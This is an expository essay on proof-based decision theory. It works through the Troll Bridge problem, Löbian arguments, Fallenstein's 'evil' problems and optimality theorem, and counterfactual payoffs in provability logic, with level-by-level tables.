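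Suppose the agent uses the best-first search and checks crossing before wading at each payoff. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The proof of X is as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. PA proves that wading pays 0, so the search never gets as far as −10. The agent therefore crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
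4. By step 1, PA also proves that crossing pays −10. Crossing cannot have two payoffs, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. By explosion, PA then proves that crossing pays 10. That is the first implication the agent looks for, and a proof of it makes the agent cross. PA can verify all this, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
6. PA has now proved that the agent crosses and that it does not. So PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
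7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10, which is X. They relied on step 1, so the result is that if PA proves X, then X is true.
8. PA can carry out this whole argument. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent therefore finds proofs that crossing yields −10 and that wading yields 0. It finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it wades.

Demski's presentation skims step 5, and readers supplied the details in the comments. Another reader noticed that Demski supposes the agent crosses before he supposes that PA proves X, and then applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. That is not valid in general. The order above avoids the problem. X is an implication whose antecedent is that the agent crosses, so no supposition remains by step 8.

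The levels give the same result.

| Level | PA counts as | First implication that counts as provable | Move | Payoff | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | inconsistent | "if it crosses, 10" | crosses | −10 | true |
| 1 | consistent | "if it wades, 10" | wades | 0 | true |
| 2 | consistent | "if it wades, 0" | wades | 0 | true |

At level 0 everything counts as provable, so the agent crosses, and the troll destroys the bridge because PA counts as inconsistent. This outcome is a counterexample to "if it crosses, 10" at every higher level. At level 1, "if it wades, 10" has no counterexample because the agent has not waded at any lower level. The agent therefore wades, and gets 0. From level 2 on, it wades because PA proves that it gets 0 if it wades. X is true at level 0 because the agent crosses and gets −10, and true at every other level because the agent does not cross. PA therefore proves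 X.

Supposing that the agent crosses leaves only the bottom row. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy also left a single odd row, but it did no harm. In the odd row here, PA counts as inconsistent, and the troll acts on that inconsistency.

Step 5 depends on the implicit chicken rule. Demski calls the result a catch-22. Agents need a rule like this to avoid the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common than trolls, but here the rule allows a new Löbian argument against the better action. He concludes that anyone who rejects the rule would need another way to exclude spurious proofs, perhaps a full account of logical counterfactuals.

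### Caution and certainty

The first of two possible complaints about this agent is that it does not cross, and so gets 0 when it could have had 10. Demski does not press this complaint. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Wading guarantees the agent 0, and an agent that acts only on proofs has no way to weigh a likely 10 from crossing against an unlikely −10.

He objects that the agent is *certain* the bridge would blow up. Someone who cannot tell whether their logic is consistent should be unsure what would happen if they crossed. The agent has instead proved that crossing leads to disaster, and it chooses as if PA's consistency depended on whether it crosses.

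An agent can wade without having proved that crossing is bad. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) suggests that an agent could stop the Löbian proof from going through by committing itself to defy any proof that crossing is bad. Suppose the best-first agent gets an extra first line: if PA proves X, cross. At level 0 it crosses and gets −10. At level 1, X still counts as provable, so the agent crosses again, but PA now counts as consistent and the payoff is 10. At every later level, neither payoff for crossing counts as provable, so the agent wades. Demski's agent also wades, but this one does so only because it has no proof that crossing is safe.

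This repair fails if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of the extra line. If PA proves X, the agent crosses despite the proof and gets −10, so X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. This time the agent actually crosses, and the troll blows up the bridge.

### Whether the certainty is a mistake

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was perfectly sensible. One paraphrased its reasoning roughly like this: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that my logic is consistent, so my logic is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Demski accepted the paraphrase and agreed that the reasoning was not obviously pathological, but did not think it was obviously sane either.

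He compared it to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. This reasoning is backwards, because one should work out where the move leads and then judge the player by it, rather than assume partway through the calculation that whoever makes the move must be incompetent.

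The reader was not persuaded, because a player whose skill varies from day to day might reasonably take one foolish-looking move as a sign that more will follow. Demski conceded this, and agreed that the bridge argument would make sense if it were analogous to that inference. He kept a narrower objection, that the reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because of the blunders that would follow it, and those blunders are expected only because the move looks foolish.

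The proof-based agent may not be reasoning in this circular way. It has an independent reason to treat crossing as a sign of trouble, because it cannot know that crossing is safe, and an agent that needs proof would not take the risk unless something had gone wrong. Demski said he could see himself deciding that this agent belongs with the sane cases. He put more weight on agents that use probabilities, which can take calculated risks and so lack this reason. The proof-based version of Troll Bridge is therefore weaker evidence of a reasoning error, on its own, than it first appears.

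A second defence of the agent is that it does control PA's consistency, and that there is nothing odd about this. If a ball both stopped and kept rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so in that sense the ball controls PA's consistency too. Likewise, PA would be inconsistent if an agent did something its source code implies it will not do. According to this defence, anyone who finds such control absurd is tacitly assuming that PA is consistent, which the agent cannot do.

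Demski replied that this confuses two claims. PA proves that a ball does not both stop and keep rolling, since it proves "not both A and not A" for every A. It does not settle its own consistency, which is a claim about numbers that code proofs. At level 0 in the table of levels, □⊥ is true but ⊥ is still false, so the agent can cross and the bridge can blow up without contradiction. The ball is therefore a poor analogy, although Demski granted that it is not absurd in itself to think that an agent could affect PA's consistency by doing what PA proves it will not do. He objected that the collapse should not seem certain, especially when the agent believes in it only because it believes in it, and that agents who think this way do badly.

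Another reader argued that supposing something a theory leaves open should give the same result as adding it as an axiom. Supposing the axiom of choice in set theory gives set theory with choice, and supposing in PA that the agent crosses leaves only the models where PA is inconsistent. On this view the agent's conditional is correct, and the agent can be criticised only for its extreme caution. This comparison slightly overstates the case for the agent's reasoning. PA leaves open whether the agent crosses, but PA+1 proves that it does not. Anyone who trusts PA can therefore refute the added axiom, and its consequences don't show what would have happened if the agent had crossed.

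In a later comment, Demski wrote that the crux of the dispute is whether the agent is unreasonable to think it controls whether PA proves a contradiction. Defenders of proof-based decision theory had told him that this belief made perfect sense and that the problem was unfair.

### How much depends on the agent's code

A reader named Stuart objected that the proof relies on details of Demski's program, especially its final "else" clause, which keeps the agent from crossing when the search finds nothing. If that clause made the agent cross instead, the agent could cross without having proved anything about the bridge, and step 3 would fail.

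Demski gave two replies. First, if an agent reasons sensibly only with the right default action, someone has to explain how to choose that default in advance, and he doubted that anyone could. Second, the troll could be changed to destroy the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default, as well as when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The objection that the agent reasons as if it controlled PA's consistency would no longer apply, but the agent would still refuse to cross because of a circular argument that crossing is a sign of its own bad reasoning. Demski had not checked the proof for this variant in detail.

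Stuart then proposed a more general agent, which tries every payoff from highest to lowest for every action. The default action doesn't matter for this agent, because PA always proves that wading yields 0, so the search always stops by then. Stuart thought that the proof would fail for this agent and that the order of the actions wouldn't matter either. Demski answered that the argument works much as before, with a few more cases to examine, and Stuart agreed.

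The order in which the agent checks the actions does matter. Suppose it checks wading before crossing. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove "if the agent wades, it gets 10", which is the first implication the agent looks for, so the agent would wade. So if this agent crosses, PA is consistent and the bridge holds. This is a short, ordinary proof that crossing yields 10, and PA can carry it out. PA does not prove that wading yields 10, because if it did, the agent would wade and not get 10, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore finds the proof about crossing, crosses and gets 10.

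So needing a proof does not by itself prevent an agent from crossing a bridge that is safe only if PA is consistent. Inferring the state of its logic from its action helps this agent, because it could cross only if PA were consistent.

Demski's second reply also covers this case if the troll instead blows up the bridge when PA+1 is inconsistent, which is a weaker condition than PA being inconsistent. The agent that checks wading first now behaves as follows.

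| Level | PA+1 counts as | Move | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | inconsistent | wades | 0 |
| 1 | inconsistent | crosses | −10 |
| 2 and above | consistent | wades | 0 |

The agent crosses only at level 1, where the troll blows up the bridge. PA again proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent wades. Reversing the order has moved the failure up one level. Stuart was right that the original proof depends on the program, but changing the program is not a general defence, because each of these agents still judges crossing by the rows in which it crosses.

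### From the action back to its cause

Another reader suggested that the agent's belief is right for an observer but wrong for the agent. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. An agent that is still deciding should consider what crossing would cause and ignore what it would reveal. Demski agreed and said this was the problem he was pointing at. A proof-based agent chooses using the only kind of conditional it has, which is the kind that suits an observer.

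Eisenstat had already identified the step where logical implication differs from a counterfactual. In his proof it is step 2, which goes from "the agent takes action 1" to "its search succeeded". In the bridge proof it is step 3. The search causes the action, so the proof reasons backwards from effect to cause. This inference is logically valid, but Eisenstat argues that it does not capture what people mean when they ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In a causal graph, cutting the arrows that lead into the action prevents such inferences. He concludes that nobody yet has a good equivalent of this cut for logical statements.

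One commenter on *Troll Bridge* proposed ordering statements by cause and having the agent accept a proof about a payoff only if the action provably causes the payoff. The commenter then tested this rule on a bridge that is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and crossing yields 10. The rule would forbid this reasoning, although the conclusion looks right. The reply was that the agent does not need to reason backward from crossing to safety. "The bridge is safe" is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence, so it has a proof in PA that does not involve the agent.

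The commenter tried again with a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent decides to cross. This description has to mention the agent, but it does not settle what the agent should do. Suppose a bridge is unsafe whatever the agent does, and the agent stays off it. Then "the bridge is safe if and only if the agent crosses" is also true, because both halves are false, yet staying off is still the right decision. A true equivalence does not show which side depends on the other, and a proof search works only with implications and equivalences.

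Forbidding every inference from an action to the mathematics behind it would also go too far. In the discussion of the revised proof-length conjecture, one participant noticed that Eisenstat's second counterexample uses the same backward step as his first, but still considered the conjecture the best available candidate. Some inference of this kind seemed necessary to the participant if supposing a different action should also change what a closely related algorithm does. Updateless agents cooperate with their copies because of this connection between their own action and the copy's. A satisfactory rule would have to let the agent infer its copy's move from its own without letting it infer that arithmetic is inconsistent.

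Demski compares the agent's mistake to the standard objection to evidential decision theory, the smoking lesion. In that story, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking is therefore evidence of cancer, and evidential decision theory seems to advise against it, even for someone who would enjoy it and whose health it would not affect. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, because it would lead the agent to cross and the troll to blow up the bridge. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence of the inconsistency.

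Demski attributes the resemblance to a method that evidential decision theory and proof-based decision theory share. Both add the action to what the agent knows and look at what the world is like under that assumption, as if the agent had observed itself acting. He came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion" because he was dissatisfied with the original story's setup. Troll Bridge is stranger, though, because some people in the smoking story do have the lesion, whereas PA is consistent as far as anyone knows, and the agent refuses to cross because of a defect it does not have.

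Demski acknowledges that the comparison alone does not show that evidential decision theory fails on the bridge, so he also gives a version for agents that use probabilities. In that version, the agent refuses to cross no matter how small the loss from an explosion. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he argues that evidential decision theory gives the correct counterfactuals, but he still calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning".

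## Problems built to defeat one agent, and what a stronger proof system repairs

Defenders of the proof-based agent can reply to Troll Bridge that anyone can make an agent fail by designing a problem around it. The LessWrong forum contributor drnickbone showed that every decision theory does worse than some simple rival on some problem, even if the payoff has to depend only on the action and not on how the agent chose it.

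drnickbone's target was timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory, which also treats one choice as settling what every copy of the algorithm does. A crude way to defeat it is a predictor that leaves a box empty for anyone who runs the theory. drnickbone calls this problem Discrimination and sets it aside as unfair, because two agents who take the same boxes can get different amounts.

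A subtler case modifies Newcomb's problem. Box A holds $1,000. Before the agent arrives, the predictor simulates how an agent that uses timeless decision theory would act in this same problem, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes only box B. A real agent that uses timeless decision theory knows that its choice will match the simulated one, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. An agent that uses causal decision theory can work out what the simulated agent did, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The rule is the same for every agent, since any two agents who take the same boxes get the same amount.

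Choosing at random does not help the targeted agent. In another of drnickbone's problems, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes a timeless agent is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if several tie. The timeless agent's best strategy is to pick each box with equal probability, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. A causal agent works out that this tie puts the money in box 1, and takes that box.

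### What counts as a fair problem

Fallenstein called such problems "evil" and restated them in provability logic. In this version, a decision problem is a list of formulas P(a), one for each outcome, where a stands for the agent's action. A modal decision theory is a list of formulas T(u), one for each action, where u stands for the outcome. Every mention of the outcome in T must be inside a box, so the agent can use only what is provable about the problem. This restriction is needed because the problem may run the agent, and if the agent also ran the problem, neither would finish. By the fixed point theorem, each pairing of a theory with a problem then has exactly one result.

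A problem is provably extensional if PA proves, for any two agents with actions a and b,

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

In words, if the two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome. This is the formal counterpart of drnickbone's idea of fairness.

Extensionality requires a problem to give the same outcome to any two agents that act alike, even if PA doesn't prove that they do. When PA does prove it, the outcomes are the same in every problem, because a rule in *A primer on provability logic* allows one formula to replace another, even inside a box, if PA proves them equivalent. But suppose one agent always goes left and another goes left exactly when PA is consistent. Both go left, but PA proves this only of the first. A payoff that depends on whether PA proves that the agent goes left would differ between them, so it is not extensional.

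A payoff rule that mentions the action only outside boxes is always extensional, meaning that in the table of levels, the payoff at each level depends only on the level and the action taken there. Troll Bridge meets this condition because the troll checks PA, not the agent. For any agent, crossing pays −10 at level 0 and 10 at every higher level, and wading always pays 0.

The evil problem for a theory T gives an agent 5 if it takes the same action B that T takes in this problem, and 10 if it takes a different one. The definition is circular, but T refers to the problem only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem guarantees that B exists. T itself takes B and gets 5, while an agent that always takes some other action gets 10 without any reasoning. The payoff rule refers to the agent's action only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. Since every modal decision theory has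 an evil problem, none of them does best on all fair problems.

### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein also proved a positive result, adapting earlier work with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares on agents that search for proofs of limited length. The first version adds an axiom to PA that states the true payoff of every action in one particular extensional problem. A best-first agent that searches for proofs in this larger theory gets the best outcome available to any agent. Paul Christiano suggested comparing the agent with a single rival instead. If the agent's theory proves what the rival does and what payoff it gets, the agent does at least as well, since it can take the same action and receive the same payoff.

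These axioms are tailored to one problem. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that consistency axioms are enough. For every provably extensional problem, there is a number N such that, for every n ≥ N, the best-first agent that searches for proofs in PA+n gets the best outcome. The table of levels shows why.

1. Suppose an agent always takes action i. Its payoff is then described by statements built only from ⊥, □ and the ordinary connectives. The column for any such statement settles on one value. There are finitely many actions, so from some level N upward each of them brings its true payoff.
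2. Because the problem is extensional, the same holds for any agent that takes i at those levels. So for n of at least N, PA+n proves "if the agent takes i, it gets i's true payoff" for every action i.
3. The agent searches from the best outcome down. It stops no later than the round for the highest true payoff, because by then it has a proof for an action that brings it.
4. Because PA+n, like PA, proves only truths, the agent gets the payoff it was searching for when it stopped. No action brings more than the highest true payoff, so this is what it gets.

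Fallenstein confirmed that the result should also hold for agents with an explicit chicken rule. The result does not extend to payoffs that depend on what is provable about the agent's action.

The agent needs the extra axioms because low levels can have the wrong payoffs, and a false premise might hold there for the wrong reasons. An agent that uses PA+n ignores levels 0 to n − 1 when it checks whether an implication is provable.

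### Two problems, level by level

*A primer on provability logic* notes that a computer can decide which statements of this kind are provable, though long ones may take a lot of computation. Fallenstein and Soares published a program that computes what modal UDT does in a given problem, and it exposed an error in one of their whiteboard proofs. The two tables below are hand calculations from the definitions, not output from that program or results from the literature.

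The first table shows the evil problem for the best-first agent that uses PA. There are two boxes, left and right. A visiting agent gets 10 for taking the box that the PA agent leaves and 5 for taking the same one. The visitor is a best-first agent that uses PA+1, and both agents check left before right.

| Level | PA agent takes | PA+1 agent takes | PA+1 agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | left | 5 |
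| 1 | right | left | 10 |
| 2 | left | left | 5 |
| 3 and above | left | right | 10 |

The PA agent gets 5 at every level, because it always matches itself. At level 0 it accepts "left pays 10". At level 1 that claim has a counterexample, so the agent accepts "right pays 10" and takes the right box. From level 2 on, both claims have counterexamples, so it accepts "left pays 5".

The PA+1 agent ignores level 0, so at level 1 it has no rows to check and takes the left box, which pays 10. At level 2 that result supports "left pays 10", so the agent takes the left box again, but gets only 5. At level 3 it therefore rejects that claim and accepts "right pays 10", which has no counterexample. It takes the right box and gets 10 at this level and every higher one, so it wins.

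However, the PA+1 agent wins partly by luck, because it checks left before right. If it checked right first, it would take the left box and get 5. The PA agent takes the left box from level 2 upward but not at level 1, so PA+1 does not prove which box the PA agent takes. PA+2 does prove this, and a PA+2 agent gets 10 in either order. The theorem's guarantee therefore starts at n = 2 here, although an agent with a weaker theory may also succeed.

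The second table covers Troll Bridge again, with an agent that uses PA+1 and checks crossing before wading. The troll tests the consistency of PA in one version and of PA+1 in the other.

| Level | Move when the troll tests PA | Payoff | Move when the troll tests PA+1 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | crosses | −10 | crosses | −10 |
| 1 | crosses | 10 | crosses | −10 |
| 2 and above | crosses | 10 | wades | 0 |

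Against the original troll, the agent ignores the only level at which the bridge blows up. It crosses safely at level 1, and every later check confirms that crossing yields 10. The same change of axioms also repairs the agent in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, so it takes the action that yields 10.

When the troll tests PA+1, level 1 is dangerous too, and the agent does not ignore that level. At level 1 it crosses and gets −10. This gives "crossing yields 10" a counterexample from level 2 on, so the agent wades at those levels. It has also proved that crossing yields −10, just as the PA agent did against the original troll. A PA+2 agent would cross against this troll but wade against one that tested PA+2. Some n is large enough for any fixed problem, but no single n works against every troll.

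### Two ways to judge a choice

One way to judge a choice is to ask whether another agent would have done better in the same problem. The PA agent fails this test in the evil problem, where it gets 5 and an agent that always takes the right box gets 10. But every modal decision theory fails the test on some problem, so a single failure is weak evidence of a fault.

Christiano defended updateless agents against a similar problem by arguing that the winning agent had to think for longer than the losing one, and so won because it knew more, not because it was wiser. This does not explain why an agent that knows nothing and always takes the right-hand box also wins, but that agent has an advantage only in problems where the right-hand box is the better choice.

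Another way is to ask whether *this* agent would have done better by acting otherwise. If the PA agent had taken the right box, the copy of its algorithm inside the problem would have taken it too, and the payoff would still have been 5. At level 1 of the first table, PA proves that the agent gets 5 if it takes the left box and 5 if it takes the right one, and both conditionals are sensible. The false premise has not misled the agent, because it had no better choice. A causal decision theorist would disagree, because on that view the copy has already chosen, and its choice would stay the same if the agent acted differently.

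The PA agent fails by both standards on Troll Bridge. An agent that always crosses gets 10, and so would the PA agent if it crossed, since PA is consistent whatever the agent does. But the second standard, whether the agent would have done better by acting otherwise, is only as reliable as the counterfactual used to apply it. The PA agent has proved that crossing would have brought −10, so it cannot discover its failure by applying that standard itself.

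That counterfactual does not follow from extensionality. In both problems one can list the true payoff of each action: 10 for crossing and 0 for wading in the first, 5 for left and 10 for right in the second. The first list correctly describes what the PA agent would get by acting otherwise, but the second holds the copy's move fixed at "left", so it is wrong, at least for anyone who thinks that copies move together. Each payoff depends on a fact as well as on the action, namely PA's consistency in the first problem and the copy's move in the second. The PA agent is right to let the copy's move vary with its own and wrong to let PA's consistency vary, but the definition of a fair problem does not distinguish these two facts.

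A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a defence of functional decision theory, makes a related distinction. The commenter sees causal decision theory as a way to find the most rational action in a given situation, and updateless and functional decision theory as ways to find the most rational algorithm across all situations. On this view, Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical because a rational algorithm takes an irrational action. When algorithms are compared across all situations, an evil problem lowers an algorithm's score, but how much this matters depends on which other problems count and how often the agent would meet them.

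### Whether unfairness is an excuse

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues for setting unfair problems aside because they cancel out. If one predictor gives $1,000,000 only to agents that run causal decision theory, another could give it only to agents that run functional decision theory. The argument uses an imagined overall score for each theory, in which every problem has a weight. If mirror-image problems get equal weights, the unfair ones favour neither theory, and only the fair ones affect which theory scores higher.

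Much of this carries over to evil problems. They are fair by the formal definition, but every theory has one, so having one is no reason to prefer a rival theory. The cancellation depends on the equal weights, though. If one decision theory became common, problems aimed at it might become common too.

People also disagree about what fairness requires. Another commenter on the post considers Newcomb's problem unfair because the predictor rewards people for passing up the action with the better causal effects. Calling a problem unfair may therefore just restate the disagreement between decision theories.

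The cancellation argument is about scores, but the main complaint about Troll Bridge is that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up. That belief would be wrong even if the problem were given no weight in comparing theories. The troll also doesn't single out the agent, since it would let any agent cross safely as long as PA is consistent.

One could have the troll test whatever theory the visitor uses. The payoff would then depend on the visitor's code, so the optimality theorem would not apply, and every best-first PA+n agent that checks crossing first would wade. The setup differs from drnickbone's similar Discrimination problem, in which the victim gets less for the same action. Here, the agents stay off the bridge to avoid a punishment, but each of their theories is consistent, so the troll would never blow up the bridge and every agent that crossed would get 10.

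In *Troll Bridge*, Demski discusses a case where the complaint of unfairness is more convincing. The troll blows up the bridge unless a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, already has a record of successful crossings. The learner can never start such a record, so it never learns to cross. Demski regards this as merely tormenting the learner. Crossing goes badly every time, and there is nothing wrong with how the learner responds.

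Demski also rejects the idea that one must first define a "dumb reason" in general and then check which agents act on one. A reader had proposed that crossing is dumb whenever there is a proof that crossing is bad. Demski replied that this assumes proofs are the right way to evaluate actions, which is the point in dispute. He prefers to criticise each decision theory by a standard its own supporters would accept. Under that method, a troll designed for one kind of agent is a legitimate test of how that agent reasons, regardless of how the agent would score on other problems.

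## A payoff that depends on whether the action was provably ruled out

The troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent, whatever PA proves about the agent. By March 2015, two months before the workshop that led to Troll Bridge, Fallenstein had published a problem in which the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent's own choice. The agent has two actions:

- Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1. In that case it pays 0.
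- Action 2 always pays 5.

Let A stand for "the agent takes action 1". The payoff is 10 if A is true and □¬A is false, and 0 if both are true. Logicians often read ¬□¬A as "A is possible", meaning that A holds in at least one model of PA. On this reading, the payoff for action 1 is 10 if it was possible for the agent to take it, and 0 if not.

To receive the 0, an agent would have to take an action that PA proves it does not take. PA proves only truths, so this cannot happen, and every agent that takes action 1 gets 10. The simplest example is an agent that always takes action 1, without any reasoning. PA proves that this agent takes action 1, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent.

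PA does not prove that this agent gets 10, because that would mean proving that action 1 is possible in the sense just given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Provability Logic* explains that "PA proves that S is possible" can hold only at the end-points of the structures that model provability, where every statement counts as provable. Level 0 is the only end-point in the table of levels. The agent gets 0 for taking action 1 at that level and 10 at every higher level.

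### Why the proof-based agent takes action 2

Suppose the best-first agent searches for proofs in PA and checks action 1 before action 2. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that the agent does not take action 1". Fallenstein proves X using Löb's theorem.

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. By the payoff rule, X implies that the agent gets 0 if it takes action 1. So PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0".
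3. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1.
4. PA proves that action 2 pays 5, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent therefore takes action 1 only if it has found a proof that action 1 pays 10 or a proof that it pays 5.
5. By step 2, PA also proves that action 1 pays 0. One action cannot have two payoffs, so PA proves that the agent does not take action 1.
6. Steps 3 to 5 show that if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it does not. This is X, so if PA proves X, then X is true.
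7. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X.

If the agent took action 1, X would imply that PA had proved a falsehood. So the agent takes action 2 and gets 5, having proved that action 1 would have paid 0.

Löb's theorem also gives a shorter explanation. "If the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10" is equivalent to "if PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, then the agent does not take action 1". This has the form □S → S, where S is "the agent does not take action 1", and PA proves such a sentence only if it proves S. So if PA proves that action 1 has a payoff of 10, the agent does not take action 1. No agent, however it chooses, can take action 1 on the basis of a PA-proof that the payoff is 10.

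The levels confirm the result and show that the search order makes no difference to an agent that uses PA. This table and the ones below are again hand calculations from the definitions.

| Level | Checks action 1 first | Payoff | Checks action 2 first | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | 0 | action 2 | 5 |
| 1 | action 2 | 5 | action 1 | 0 |
| 2 and above | action 2 | 5 | action 2 | 5 |

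If the agent checks action 1 first, it accepts "action 1 pays 10" at level 0, where everything counts as provable. The claim that the agent does not take action 1 therefore also counts as provable, so the agent gets 0. At level 1 it accepts "action 2 pays 10", which has no counterexample yet. From level 2 on, it accepts "action 2 pays 5".

If the agent checks action 2 first, it takes action 1 only at level 1. In Troll Bridge, an agent that checked wading first crossed safely because PA counts as consistent at level 1. But here the agent did not take action 1 at level 0, so "the agent does not take action 1" counts as provable at level 1, and the agent gets 0.

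More generally, an agent that takes action 1 at any level gets 0 at the lowest level where it does so, because it did not take action 1 at any level below. An agent with an explicit chicken rule makes the same moves as the best-first agent in both halves of the table.

### What action 1 would have paid

If we suppose that the agent takes action 1, only the row in which it does so remains, and in that row PA "proves" that it does not. The supposition therefore contradicts the fact that the payoff depends on. Fallenstein says the correct counterfactual payoff is intuitively 10, and there is a good argument for that intuition.

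The payoff for action 1 is 10 whether we hold fixed what PA proves or let what it proves about the agent change with the action, as we would with a reliable predictor. In the first case, PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1, because the agent takes it at one level of the table. In the second, PA would still prove only truths, so it would not prove that the agent avoids the action it takes. The evil problem was harder to judge because holding the copy's move fixed gave a different answer from letting it vary.

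We get the answer 0 only by supposing that the agent acts and that PA is wrong about it. A defender of the agent could reply, as readers of *Troll Bridge* did, that a program with this code would take action 1 only if PA had proved something false. But that is again inferring the cause from the action, and the supposed cause here is an error that PA does not make.

The payoff is also fair in the informal sense that any two agents that take the same action receive the same amount, 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Fallenstein suspected that the problem was not *provably* extensional but had not tried to show it. We can confirm this by comparing an agent that always takes action 1 with an agent that takes it exactly when PA is consistent. At level 1 both take action 1, but the first gets 10 and the second gets 0, because the second did not take action 1 at level 0. So PA does not prove that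 agents that take the same action receive the same amount, and the optimality theorem does not apply.

Benson-Tilsen's result that it is safe to start every search at the highest payoff does not apply either. It assumes that PA proves the true payoff of each action, but here PA proves that action 1 has a payoff of 0.

### First-person and third-person counterfactuals

In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein distinguishes two uses of such suppositions. An agent deciding whether to take an action uses a first-person counterfactual to consider what would happen if it did. Someone uses a third-person counterfactual to judge whether another agent should have acted differently. The proof-based agent chooses by first-person counterfactuals, but a theorem stating that its choices are optimal needs third-person ones, because it compares what the agent did with what it could have done.

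The optimality theorem uses a physical third-person counterfactual (how another agent would have done) rather than a logical one (how this agent would have done if it had acted otherwise). When Easwaran visited MIRI for two days, the group discussed both kinds on the first morning and chose the physical kind because it seemed easier to reason about. They had a first version of the theorem soon afterwards. Fallenstein still thought the logical kind was the one people really care about.

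Anyone with a good method for judging other agents could build an agent that applies the method to itself. In *A different angle on UDT*, Soares tries the reverse, turning an agent's own method of choice into a way of judging others. His procedure, GlobalUDT, takes descriptions of an environment and an agent in it, and runs the best-first search to find the agent's best strategy. Giving the procedure a description of an agent that itself runs GlobalUDT recovers the ordinary proof-based agent.

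Soares knew the procedure fails for some agents, such as the program that always returns Low. But he claimed that it always finds the best strategy for the proof-based agent, because any spurious proofs it found would favour the strategy that really was best. Fallenstein's problem is a counterexample if action 1 would have paid 10, because the search returns action 2 for the proof-based agent. The misleading conditional about action 1 does not arise in the way Soares had in mind, since PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1.

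Soares also explained why the search works as well as it does on the proof-based agent. Predicting what that agent does requires knowing that PA is consistent, which a search in PA cannot prove. A search in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove it, so he warned that such a search would recommend bad strategies for an agent that uses PA.

Fallenstein's problem illustrates that warning in an odd way. PA+1 proves that the agent that checks action 1 first does not take it. By explosion, a search in PA+1 then finds a proof that action 1 yields 10, and recommends it. The recommendation is right only by accident, because the same search would still recommend action 1 if it yielded 0 in every case.

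### A test that gives no warning

Fallenstein's test for trusting a counterfactual accepts a provable implication about an action only if PA does not refute the action. The test has three possible results for a given action, and each corresponds to a pattern in the table of levels.

| Result | What PA proves | Rows in which the agent takes the action |
|---|---|---|
| The action leads to an outcome | one outcome follows, and the action is not refuted | at least one row, always with the same outcome |
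| Not enough counterfactuals | the agent does not take the action | none |
| Ambiguous counterfactuals | no single outcome follows | at least two rows with different outcomes |

Fallenstein calls an agent and its environment "fully informative" when every action leads to some outcome. The agent then acts optimally, by the standard of the test, if no other action leads to a better outcome. The best-first agent always meets this standard in a fully informative case, because it gets the best outcome that PA proves to follow from any action. Fallenstein calls this result rather trivial.

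Some harmless cases are not fully informative. For example, PA refutes taking the five when the agent in the five-and-ten problem checks 10 first. Fallenstein therefore calls an agent and its environment "sufficiently informative" if they are fully informative or if PA proves that some action brings the best outcome on the list. The second condition is enough because the agent then gets that outcome.

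Fallenstein's own problem meets the stricter condition. PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and that action 2 yields 5. It rules out neither action, because the agent takes each of them at some level. The case is fully informative, and by the test's standard the agent acts optimally by taking action 2, even though action 1 would have yielded 10.

The agent's poor result is not very surprising by itself, since every decision theory does badly on some evil problem and an agent that uses PA sometimes needs stronger axioms. Fallenstein considers the test's failure more serious, because the test should reveal when PA is too weak to evaluate the actions. Instead, it gives a definite answer for each action, and the answer for action 1 is wrong.

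Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length fails on this problem for the same reason. PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0" and does not prove the opposite implication, so the conjecture also gives 0 as the counterfactual payoff. Fallenstein pointed this out when Eisenstat announced his counterexample. This problem is older than the conjecture, so a counterexample already existed when Garrabrant proposed it.

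### Where ignorance is the right result

For contrast, Fallenstein considers a problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. Here the rewarded action pays 10 and the other pays 0. Fallenstein expected the PA agent to be unable to prove what either action pays, and so to take its default action. Working through the levels gives a slightly different result for an agent that checks action 1 first.

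| Level | Move | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | 0 |
| 1 | action 2 | 0 |
| 2 | action 1 | 10 |
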